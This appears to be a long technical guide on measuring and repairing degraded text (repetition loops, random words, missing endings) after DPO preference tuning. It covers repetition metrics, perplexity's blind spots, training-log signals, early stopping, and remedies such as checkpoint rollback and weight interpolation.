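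The share of distinct n-grams also measures repetition, and it falls as repetition rises. The share of distinct bigrams is 100 per cent in the first sentence and 56 per cent in the looping one. For single words, this measure is called the type-token ratio. Pooling the n-grams of many answers also reveals stock phrases. If 100 answers all open with the same sentence, the pooled share falls even if no single answer repeats itself.

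Both measures depend on length, because even healthy text repeats common word pairs such as "of the" as it gets longer. A developer should compare passages of equal length and include the end of each answer, where loops are most likely. Averages can also hide a rare failure. If 2 per cent of answers score 95 per cent and the rest score 1 per cent, the average is only 2.9 per cent. The share of answers above a threshold is more informative.

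### Why perplexity misses loops

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so an average of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20. More predictable text has lower perplexity. A separate model should score the text, because the policy may assign high probability to its own faulty text.

A separate model can also predict a loop once it has begun. Suppose an answer has 20 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by 180 looping tokens at 0.1 nats each. The average is 0.39 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 1.5. This looks far better than the perplexity of about 20 for ordinary text.

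Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tried to make four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, write about each of 60 concepts. They used prompting, supervised fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. They used a judge model to score fluency from 0 to 2 and another model to measure perplexity. These are some of their examples.

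| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| A loop of "carrots are carrot" | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with judged fluency, while the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81. Effective steering of base models often reduced fluency, mostly by making them repeat the target concept, and a type-token ratio detects such repetition. The study did not train any of the models with DPO, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage as well.

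In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia-6.9B continue passages about genetics. They counted the six-token windows in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the count from 1,337 to 8,787 and made the text more repetitive.

One remedy is to measure word variety as well as perplexity. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a text generator tuned towards a reward without DPO. Perplexity and the entropy of word frequencies both fell as its samples collapsed into a few repeated tokens. A fall in both is a warning of such collapse, whereas a fall in perplexity alone may only mean plainer prose.

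Roe and colleagues use block perplexity, which scores a short slice of text without the words before it, so the scoring model cannot use earlier repeats to predict the slice. But a loop of one word still repeats inside the slice, and the missing context can make good text seem improbable to the model. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that even the six-token windows with the highest perplexity when scored without context were coherent.

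Perplexity is much better at detecting random words. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SimPO from a fine-tuned checkpoint, using the settings its developers recommend. Tripling the length of training raised the perplexity of its samples under the starting model from about 4 to 47, while the share of samples that a repetition test flagged fell from 1.3 per cent to zero. Perplexity can therefore be suspiciously low or suspiciously high, and an average can hide both. If half the answers loop at 0.39 nats per token and half are random words at 5.61, the average is an ordinary 3 nats.

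### Language, length and endings

Developers can use language identification software to count answers that are not in the language of the prompt. The software is unreliable on short answers, names and code. It can also miss a single sentence in another language when it labels a whole answer, so it helps to test each sentence separately. Counting characters from unexpected scripts catches stray Chinese in an English answer, but not stray Spanish.

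Measuring length requires both the number of tokens and the share of answers that reach the length limit without an end-of-text token. The share does not detect answers that are getting shorter, and a low limit makes it count healthy long answers as unfinished.

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, show why length alone can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a therapist for autistic children, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on 912 preference pairs that discouraged it from agreeing with a child's mistakes. DPO raised the share of answers that avoided this fault from 58 to 87 per cent, as judged by GPT-4.1, but it also changed the text.

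| Model | Average tokens | Answers of 30 tokens or more | Repeated 4-grams | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.8 | 33.0% | 0.8% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 9.5 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.1% | 90.9% |
| SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 97.9% |

The original model wrote the longest answers but repeated itself less than the DPO model. Longer answers are therefore a sign of damage only when repetition also rises, as it did after DPO.

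To find the cause, Lai and colleagues gave each model a complete reference answer and recorded the probability of the end-of-text token after it. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after fine-tuning. The check needs no sampling, but a low probability is not always a fault, since a good answer could often continue. The chosen answers were also slightly longer than the rejected ones (16 characters against 13), which may have encouraged longer outputs.

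### Judge models and human readers

A judge model can detect faults that no count can, if its instructions separate fluency from preference. A judge asked to pick the better of two answers may choose one that is helpful but clumsy. Macocco and colleagues told their judge to ignore relevance, completeness and informativeness. They also scored about 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. The judge gave the same fluency score in 85 per cent of cases and differed by two points in only 15 cases. Asking for the score before the explanation improved agreement and used far fewer tokens.

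Gradual changes in style are harder for a judge to detect. Roe and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini still gave fairly high coherence scores to DPO models whose sentences had become very short. A judge that is given one answer at a time also cannot detect that every answer sounds alike. Showing it several answers from the same model would help, as would measuring sentence length.

Human readers can judge both, but they are slow and do not always use a scale in the same way. When three clinicians rated 50 simulated therapy dialogues for Lai and colleagues, they agreed fairly well on how the models ranked but only moderately on the scores. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem. Samuel and colleagues asked five native Norwegian speakers which of two outputs was more fluent. In 67.5 per cent of comparisons, the speakers preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own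 answers to one fine-tuned on machine translations.

Reading a small sample can miss rare failures. If 1 per cent of answers loop, a random sample of 50 will contain no looping answers about 61 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 will contain none about 5 per cent of the time.

### Fluency after DPO

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reports the largest set of before-and-after measurements. Li, Yong and Bach trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They gave the models about 1,000 toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt. The table counts a result as toxic if at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, and its perplexity figures were computed with a separate multilingual model.

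| Model | Toxic results | Median perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

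Perplexity rose by 13 to 37 per cent after DPO. Part of the rise probably reflects reduced toxicity, because a polite continuation of a hateful sentence is harder to predict than another insult. For mGPT, the perplexity distributions before and after DPO largely overlapped, which Li, Yong and Bach take as a sign of minimal degeneration. It is harder to find a harmless explanation for the loss of variety in Aya-23's text.

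The design would also miss some kinds of collapse. Twenty tokens are too few to show a loop of long sentences. The researchers used medians because even the untrained models sometimes produced degenerate text with extreme perplexity, but a median would hardly move if one continuation in ten became a loop. They tested five learning rates on mGPT, from 10^−7 to 10^−5, and higher rates reduced toxicity more but raised perplexity.

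Roe and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first round used 100 pairs to teach a trait, such as a mystical tone or a belief in luck. Each later round continued training from the latest model, using that model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. In one run with the mystical tone, the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth round, though judged coherence had fallen only a little.

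In the runs on luck, coherence fell sharply with 120 pairs per round at β = 0.025 and with 160 pairs at β = 0.025 or 0.05. These settings combined the most data with the smallest values of β in a sweep that went up to 0.4. Paech and colleagues also saw writing quality fall at low β. Each round replaced the reference model with the latest model, which may have added to the drift.

A single run of ordinary DPO can leave generated text largely intact. *ECHO* trained the base version of Llama-2-7B with several losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs, then used a reward model to compare each trained model's samples with those of the starting model.

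| Loss | Length of training | Degenerate samples | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged log-probabilities with a reference, β = 0.12 | 1× | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 0.7% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 1% | 66% |

The first row confirms the earlier warning about using an ordinary β with averaged log-probabilities. Such a loss keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 nats per token, compared with 0.3 for DPO. SimPO has a low win rate despite producing so few degenerate samples because of the random-word problem described earlier. The DPO results are reassuring for this model and dataset, but most settings had only one run, and the starting model was easy to beat because it had no instruction training.

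### When DPO reduces repetition

DPO can even correct repetition. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, collected prompts that had made their models loop. For each prompt, they used the repetitive answer as the rejected response and a clean answer as the chosen one. They counted an answer as repetitive if it contained a string of more than 20 characters at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters at least twice in a row. They called a repetition a cycle if it continued until the model's context was full.

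They kept only pairs in which both answers had a perplexity typical of the model's own writing. This left about 7,000 of 40,000 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter one. The results below are for test prompts that tended to cause loops.

| Model | Answers with cycles | Answers with repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% → 0.42% | 11.7% → 3.55% |
| 29B | 9.41% → 2.42% | 20.43% → 8.71% |

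Lowering the probability of rejected answers is therefore not enough on its own to damage text. In this experiment, the rejected answers were faults that the model itself produced, so making them less likely was useful, and squeezing is weaker when the rejected answer is already likely. The researchers also discarded runs that lowered scores on standard benchmarks. The experiment does not show that on-policy data always protects fluency, because the labels targeted repetition directly.

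### A test protocol

A developer can start by testing every checkpoint on the same set of about 300 prompts. Roughly half should resemble the training data. The rest should cover other topics, other languages the model supports, long answers and any prompts known to cause loops. Other topics are included because DPO can change text that appears in none of the preference pairs. The chat format, random seeds and length limit should stay the same across checkpoints, and the limit should be well above the length of a normal answer.

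The reference model should answer the same prompts as the DPO-trained model, under the same settings. Without this baseline, a developer may blame DPO for faults the reference model already had. Generating a second set of reference answers with different seeds shows how much the figures vary by chance.

The model should answer each prompt at several temperatures, such as 0, 0.7 and 1. Low temperatures expose loops, while a temperature of 1 exposes a distribution that has become too flat. Sampling should allow every token at least at temperature 1, since common sampling rules discard unlikely tokens and can hide the problem. Repetition penalties should be off in the main test. If the deployed product uses such rules or penalties, it should be tested separately with them on.

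A developer can set thresholds using the reference model's answers at each temperature. For repetition and length, the developer can flag anything above the reference's 99th percentile, which about three of its 300 answers will exceed. If fifteen of the policy's answers are flagged, the policy has clearly changed. Perplexity needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. For wrong languages and missing endings, the developer only needs to count the affected answers.

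Someone should then read all the flagged answers and about 50 random pairs of policy and reference answers. For each pair, the reader should not know which model wrote which answer, and should choose the more fluent one before considering which is more helpful. Reading ten policy answers in a row helps reveal shared phrases or shortened sentences that would look harmless in a single answer.

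## Reading the training logs, deciding when to stop and repairing a run

Testing generated text takes time, so between tests developers monitor the metrics that the training software logs every few steps. Nearly all of these are computed from the preference pairs. They can show that a run is misconfigured or has stopped learning, but they are a poor guide to which checkpoint generates the best text.

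### What a trainer logs

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents the figures that TRL, an open-source training library, records during DPO. Other trainers log similar ones.

| Logged figure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the policy fits the labels | Text outside the pairs, and equal falls in both answers |
| Reward accuracy | The share of pairs in which the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one | Whether the policy now prefers the chosen answer |
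| Margin | The average separation, in units of reward | How far the model has moved, unless divided by β |
| Chosen and rejected rewards | Whether each answer has gained or lost probability | Where the lost probability went |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | The same changes without the reference model | Differences caused only by answer length |
| Entropy | How peaked the predictions are on text in the dataset | How peaked they are on the model's own text |
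| Token accuracy | How often the most likely token matches the chosen answer | Good answers in other words |
| Average logits | Very little, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged | Probabilities |
| Gradient norm | Faulty batches, which cause spikes, and fading weights on the pairs | Text quality |

The average margin can look high even when training has barely separated most pairs. If nine pairs in ten have a margin of 0.2 and the tenth has a margin of 18, the average is about 2. Logging the 10th and 90th percentiles would reveal this. The meaning of the training figures also depends on the pass through the data. During the first pass, the software computes each batch's loss before the model has trained on that batch, so the figures behave like figures from held-out data. In later passes, they also reflect memorised pairs.

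DPO trainers do not all report the margin on the same scale. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, from early in a run, lists a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The rewards differ by 0.0215, about ten times the logged margin. The logged loss of 0.684 rules out the smaller margin. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, its average over many pairs cannot be lower than its value at the average margin, which is 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.682 for 0.0215. The software most likely multiplied by a β of 0.1 twice. Developers should calculate margins from the logged rewards before comparing two trainers.

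### Accuracy and loss against win rate

In their 2024 summarisation runs, Rafailov and colleagues found that accuracy and loss had little or no correlation with win rate for either DPO or SLiC. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive correlation with win rate, but only because larger models both fitted the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries. Within each model size, accuracy had no discernible relationship to win rate, so the IPO correlation doesn't help a developer choose between checkpoints of one model.

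*Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that accuracy counts every pair equally, however unlikely the model is to write either answer. A model can therefore improve its accuracy on text it would never produce.

The relationship between accuracy and win rate may also change during a run. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each of several checkpoints. Accuracy and win rate rose together near the reference model, but further away accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which it would rise. The paper speculates that widening the margin far from the reference model damages writing ability acquired in pretraining.

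Its accuracy is stricter than TRL's, because it counts a pair as correct only if the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. By this measure, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the reference model's wrong rankings when the validation loss was at its lowest. If the reference favours the rejected answer by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this limit is 0.31 when c is 10 and 0.05 when c is 30. The average loss can fall a long way while the loss on difficult pairs stays above these limits.

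Stopping at the lowest validation loss also fails. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* found that this rule selected a suboptimal checkpoint, and that higher validation losses went with better win rates. The paper's timings suggest that early stopping could be based on generated text instead, although the paper rules out early stopping altogether on the grounds that nobody can monitor generation quality during training. One pass over the data took 3.6 hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about half an hour on one GPU. At that rate, testing five checkpoints on 300 prompts each would take about an hour.

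### Entropy and the ten most likely tokens

Shi and colleagues looked for a signal that takes less compute in the next-token probabilities of the Command R models they had trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs covering conversation in several languages, code, tool use and safety. Each run made one pass over its dataset in batches of 32 pairs, or about 1,960 steps on UltraFeedback, and the researchers took readings every 50 steps.

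They measured quality as a win probability, which is σ applied to a reward model's score for the trained model's answer minus its score for a competitor's answer. They compared this with the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens and with those tokens' total probability.

In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy first rose and then fell. The researchers attribute this to the tokens of the chosen answer, which start as the most likely. Training lowers their probability, which at first makes the distribution more even. Once they are less likely than the alternatives, further training concentrates probability on other tokens.

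| Stage | Chosen token | Token A | Token B | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Late | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The first warning sign is a fall in entropy after an initial rise. Counts of distinct n-grams across answers did not reveal it, because they kept rising after entropy began to fall. The researchers think this continued rise came from irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

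The second sign appeared in runs with the hinge loss, where the total probability of the top ten tokens fell while entropy over those tokens kept rising. This suggests that the distribution had become too flat.

For DPO and IPO, Shi and colleagues report that the turning points of entropy "often coincide" with those of win probability. They don't give a correlation, an average distance between the two turning points or a count of false alarms. Their additional runs mostly show the same pattern. When the 35-billion-parameter model was trained on the private dataset, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in the DPO and IPO runs with the lowest likelihoods, and win probability fell too. In some 7-billion-parameter runs on the same data, entropy fell and then recovered, and win probability improved with it.

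Much less evidence supports the second sign, a fall in total top-ten probability. It did not appear in any of the additional runs, including those with the hinge loss. The paper calls both signs strong predictors, which seems fair for the entropy curves but too strong for top-ten probability. The unusually high learning rates in these runs may also have made the turns sharper than they would be at lower rates.

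There seems to be no direct replication. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the finding without testing it. The closest independent support comes from Roe and colleagues, whose runs that lost coherence showed a similar widening and narrowing. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applies a similar signal to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, flagging a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. The rule flagged the model with the most prior supervised fine-tuning, which lost 64 per cent of its entropy. Stopping that run at step 150 instead of 400 would save 62.5 per cent of the computation. This supports monitoring entropy in general, but not any particular threshold for DPO.

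Shi and colleagues also suggest stopping once entropy falls below a threshold, but propose no value. A value would be hard to reuse anyway, because the paper is inconsistent about the scale. Its formula uses base-2 logarithms, which give a maximum of 3.32 bits for ten equally likely tokens, but a footnote gives the maximum as 1. A developer should compare entropy with the same model's starting value, computed by the same code.

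High entropy can also be a sign of trouble. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) associates low entropy with repetition and high entropy with gibberish, and adjusts token choices to avoid both. TRL logs entropy over the whole vocabulary, so the value rises when the distribution flattens and falls when it sharpens. If the distribution flattens at some positions and sharpens at others, the average may barely change. Logging the entropy of the ten most likely tokens separately from their total probability avoids some of this ambiguity.

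### Signals worth adding

Two other signals can be measured on a fixed set of answers, without sampling. One is the log-likelihood of the greedy response, which rises when the squeezing effect sharpens predictions. The other is the log-likelihood of fluent answers to unrelated prompts. In the Pythia-410M test in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, both indicated trouble while the margin appeared to be improving normally. The unrelated set should leave out scrambled words, because a drop in their likelihood does no harm.

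A few hundred answers are enough, and the developer should compute these figures for the reference model too. A fall in the probability of unrelated answers is a reason to generate text sooner than planned. It doesn't prove damage, because a model that has only changed its style will also assign lower probability to old answers.

The other addition is the KL divergence on fresh samples from the model. Measuring entropy on the same samples can also reveal repetition loops, which appear as long stretches of very low entropy. Entropy measured on the dataset's answers cannot reveal these loops, because the model never continues from its own mistakes there.

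### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer trains on 64,000 pairs with β = 0.1 and 64 pairs per step, so one pass takes 1,000 steps. The developer measured a KL budget of 20 nats in a pilot run. At each checkpoint the model answers 300 held-out prompts, and a judge compares its answers with the reference model's.

| Step | Loss | Accuracy | Margin | Chosen log-ratio (nats) | KL (nats) | Top-ten entropy (bits) | Answers flagged for repetition | Win rate |
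|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 3 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 64% | 0.26 | −1 | 3 | 1.27 | 3 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.55 | −3 | 8 | 1.33 | 3 | 61% |
| 600 | 0.52 | 74% | 0.83 | −6 | 16 | 1.29 | 4 | 63% |
| 800 | 0.48 | 77% | 1.10 | −10 | 30 | 1.15 | 13 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 80% | 1.40 | −15 | 52 | 0.96 | 36 | 46% |

The loss, accuracy and margin improve at every checkpoint, so anyone using one of them to choose a checkpoint would pick step 1,000, where the model loses to its reference model. The final margin of 1.4 does not look extreme, although it corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 14 nats.

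Entropy peaks at step 400 and the win rate at step 600, while repetition and the KL divergence become unacceptable by step 800. At step 600 entropy has fallen by 3 per cent, which is too small a drop to justify abandoning a run whose text still looks good. A rule to stop when entropy halves, as in the reinforcement learning study, would never have stopped this run.

It therefore makes sense to use entropy as a trigger for closer testing and to stop on evidence from generated text. A workable rule is to stop at the first checkpoint where any of these holds:

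- the KL divergence exceeds the budget
- the number of flagged answers is clearly above the reference model's, by more than chance would explain
- the win rate is more than two standard errors of the difference below the best so far

If entropy has fallen from its peak or top-ten probability is dropping, the developer should save and test checkpoints more often. In the example, the fall at step 600 would prompt an extra test at step 700. The developer would stop the run by step 800, when the KL divergence is 30 nats and 13 answers are flagged. They would not have stopped it there based on the win rate alone, because a drop from 63 to 57 per cent is only about 1.5 standard errors with 300 prompts.

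That leaves steps 400 and 600. Their win rates differ by 2 points, and the standard error of each is nearly 3, so the data don't show which is better. In that case the checkpoint with the lower KL divergence is the safer choice, which under the rule means step 400. If the choice matters enough, the judge can compare the two models' answers directly on 1,000 new prompts. If it prefers step 600's answers 55 per cent of the time, that is about three standard errors above 50 per cent and justifies choosing step 600.

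Picking the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy win rates tends to select one that scored well partly by chance, so its measured win rate is likely to be too high. The developer should test that checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its win rate.

### Ruling out software faults

Software faults can also cause broken text after DPO. They are easy to check for, and changing β or the learning rate will not fix them.

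| Check | Expected result | Possible causes of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of each answer before the first update | Zero, apart from rounding | Wrong reference model, or a different template or truncation |
| Greedy answers from the untrained policy and the reference | The same | Different weights, tokeniser or generation settings |
| Tokens of a training prompt and a generation prompt | The same format | A missing or doubled chat template |
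| Share of answers in the pairs that keep their end-of-text token | Nearly all, chosen and rejected alike | Truncation or masking |
| Ten random pairs, read by a person | The chosen answer is usually better | Swapped labels |

A run can start with a loss of 0.693 even if the reference is wrong. If a mismatched reference makes both answers 5 nats more likely than the policy does, the gap between their rewards is zero and the loss looks normal. However, each reward starts at −0.5 when β = 0.1. Twinkle, another training toolkit, makes this kind of error easy to find because its *DPOMetric* logs the reference model's log-probabilities separately. TRL uses the starting model as the reference if the developer does not supply one, so mismatches are more likely when the developer loads a reference by hand or stores its log-probabilities and then changes the data format.

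A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Hugging Face says that TRL applies the template automatically to conversational data. It does not do this for data stored as plain strings, so the markers may be missing from training and first appear when someone chats with the model, or the developer's own code may add them twice.

Errors with the end-of-text token are harder to recognise because they resemble collapse. TRL uses this token as padding when the tokeniser has no padding token. If custom code then excludes every padding token from the loss, it also excludes the real end-of-text tokens, and the model gets no training on when to stop.

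Truncation can teach the model to run on if it removes the endings of many chosen answers but leaves the rejected ones whole. According to Mintlify's copy of the TRL documentation, the default limit is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and TRL cuts the end off anything longer. With a 400-token prompt, a 700-token chosen answer loses its last 76 tokens, including the end-of-text token, while a 500-token rejected answer stays whole. DPO then trains the model to make the end-of-text token less likely in the rejected answer, without training it to make that token more likely in the chosen one.

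Timing helps to tell the causes apart. Template and reference errors usually affect the first checkpoint, and sometimes even the untrained model if it uses the same generation code. Over-optimisation grows with the number of steps and the KL divergence. A truncation fault also grows with training, so timing doesn't distinguish it from over-optimisation. The surest test for it is a short training run that excludes every pair over the length limit.

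Swapped labels don't show up in the logs. The software treats whatever is in the chosen field as the better answer, so accuracy rises as usual.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If an earlier checkpoint passes the tests, using it is the simplest repair and the one with the most direct evidence. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 runs with weak regularisation, a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through the data was better than the final model.

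Fu and Xue found the same in repeated rounds of DPO. On prompts like the training data, the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model fell from 61.5 per cent after the second round to 59.7 after the third. On prompts from a different dataset it fell from 57.4 to 51.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that would mean no improvement over the starting model. Testing only on prompts like the training data would have missed most of that decline.

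Going back to a good checkpoint provides a usable model now, but it does not remove the cause of the collapse. Training further from that checkpoint with the same settings will probably make the model collapse again.

### Interpolating the weights

Suppose a developer saved only the final model, or wants to keep part of what later training added. The parameters θ of the trained model can then be mixed with those of the reference:

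θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ_ref + α · θ_DPO

Interpolating between the reference and trained weights gives the reference model at α = 0 and the trained model at α = 1. With LoRA, the developer only has to multiply the added update by α. The developer can test several values of α without further training.

Mixing a collapsed model's parameters with those of the reference model may reduce KL divergence by a larger fraction than it reduces the improvement in reward. For small changes in the parameters, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, while the improvement in reward grows roughly in proportion to it. Halving the change would then keep half the improvement at a quarter of the divergence. A collapsed model has usually moved too far for this approximation to be reliable, so reward and divergence need to be measured for each mixture.

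*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared ways to stop RLHF from weakening a model's other abilities. Interpolating between the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting. Averaging only the lower layers both increased reward and reduced forgetting. The paper later extended its experiments to DPO and Mistral-7B.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) mixed two summarisation models trained on different rewards. The mixtures still wrote grammatical summaries, and their perplexity lay between those of the two models. This suggests that mixing does not itself harm fluency, but neither of the original models had collapsed. If perplexity also lies between the two when one model has collapsed, a mixture will keep some of the damage.

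The gains can be too small to measure. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) mixed a small fine-tuned model with its base and averaged the scores on six tasks. The base scored 0.4141 and the fine-tuned model 0.4137. The mixture with α = 0.875 scored highest, at 0.4150, but the one with α = 0.75 scored lowest of all, at 0.4133. Such a jump between neighbouring values of α is probably noise, and the paper says the difference is too small to establish a general benefit.

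Fu and Xue instead averaged the models from earlier rounds and used the result as the reference for the next round. The third-round win rate rose from 59.7 to 63.7 per cent with equal weights and to 68.4 per cent with learned weights. This prevented a decline in later training, whereas interpolation as a repair has to undo a decline that has already happened. None of these studies began with a model that repeated text in loops after DPO.

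### Mixing the two models at decoding

Decoding-time realignment combines the predictions of the trained model and the reference model during generation, without changing either model's weights. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* cites Liu and colleagues' recommendation to use the reference model this way for finer control over regularisation.

The idea follows from the RLHF optimum, which is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Dividing β by λ changes this to π_ref · e^(λr/β), which equals

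π_ref^(1 − λ) · π_β^λ

up to a constant, where π_β is the optimum at the original β.

A λ of 0.5 therefore imitates training with twice the β, and a λ of zero restores the reference model. The formula is exact for whole responses, but the software approximates it one token at a time by averaging the two models' logits, with weight 1 − λ on the reference and λ on the trained model.

To see why this might break a loop, suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position, and that the reference model gives the repeating token a probability of 0.30 while the collapsed model gives it 0.98.

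| λ | Probability of the repeating token | Chance of repeating ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO model) | 0.98 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.5% |

Real reference models are less helpful once a loop has begun, because they also assign high probability to the loop continuing. The mixture works best if it prevents the first repetition.

The method lets a developer adjust λ after training, and even choose a different value for each use of the model. However, both models must run for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. The derivation also assumes that the DPO model is the optimum for its β, which a collapsed model is not. The evidence that the method can repair such a model is therefore weaker than the evidence for going back to an earlier checkpoint.

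### Retraining with changed settings

If no checkpoint or mixture is good enough, the developer has to train again from the reference model, and can use the logs to help decide what to change. A decline within the first quarter of a pass suggests that the learning rate is too high or β is too small, while one that begins in a later pass is a reason to train for less time.

It is worth checking the labels first. When Fu and Xue left all labels intact, the win rate rose in every round, from 58.2 to 62.0 and then 63.9 per cent. It declined late in training only when they swapped some labels, and with 70 per cent swapped it fell in every round. Cleaning the data may therefore allow a longer run at the same settings.

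Lee and colleagues trained models on Anthropic-HH with β set to 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and plotted performance against KL divergence. A small sweep like this shows whether a new setting has improved the trade-off between the two or only moved the model back along the same curve.

Changing the loss can improve the trade-off itself. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss by an importance ratio to correct for training on responses that the current policy did not generate. They cap the ratio so that a few pairs cannot dominate. They report less over-optimisation than with other remedies, especially when regularisation is weak.

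Another option is to train several models and combine them, though this takes more compute at generation time. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* combines several LoRA adapters, each trained on its own part of the data, by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each token and then rescaling. Win rates against the starting model rose and then levelled off instead of dropping. At their best checkpoints, the combined models won 76.1 per cent of comparisons for Llama and 87.2 for Mistral, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 for chi-squared preference optimisation. Using too many adapters made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each adapter had less data to learn from.
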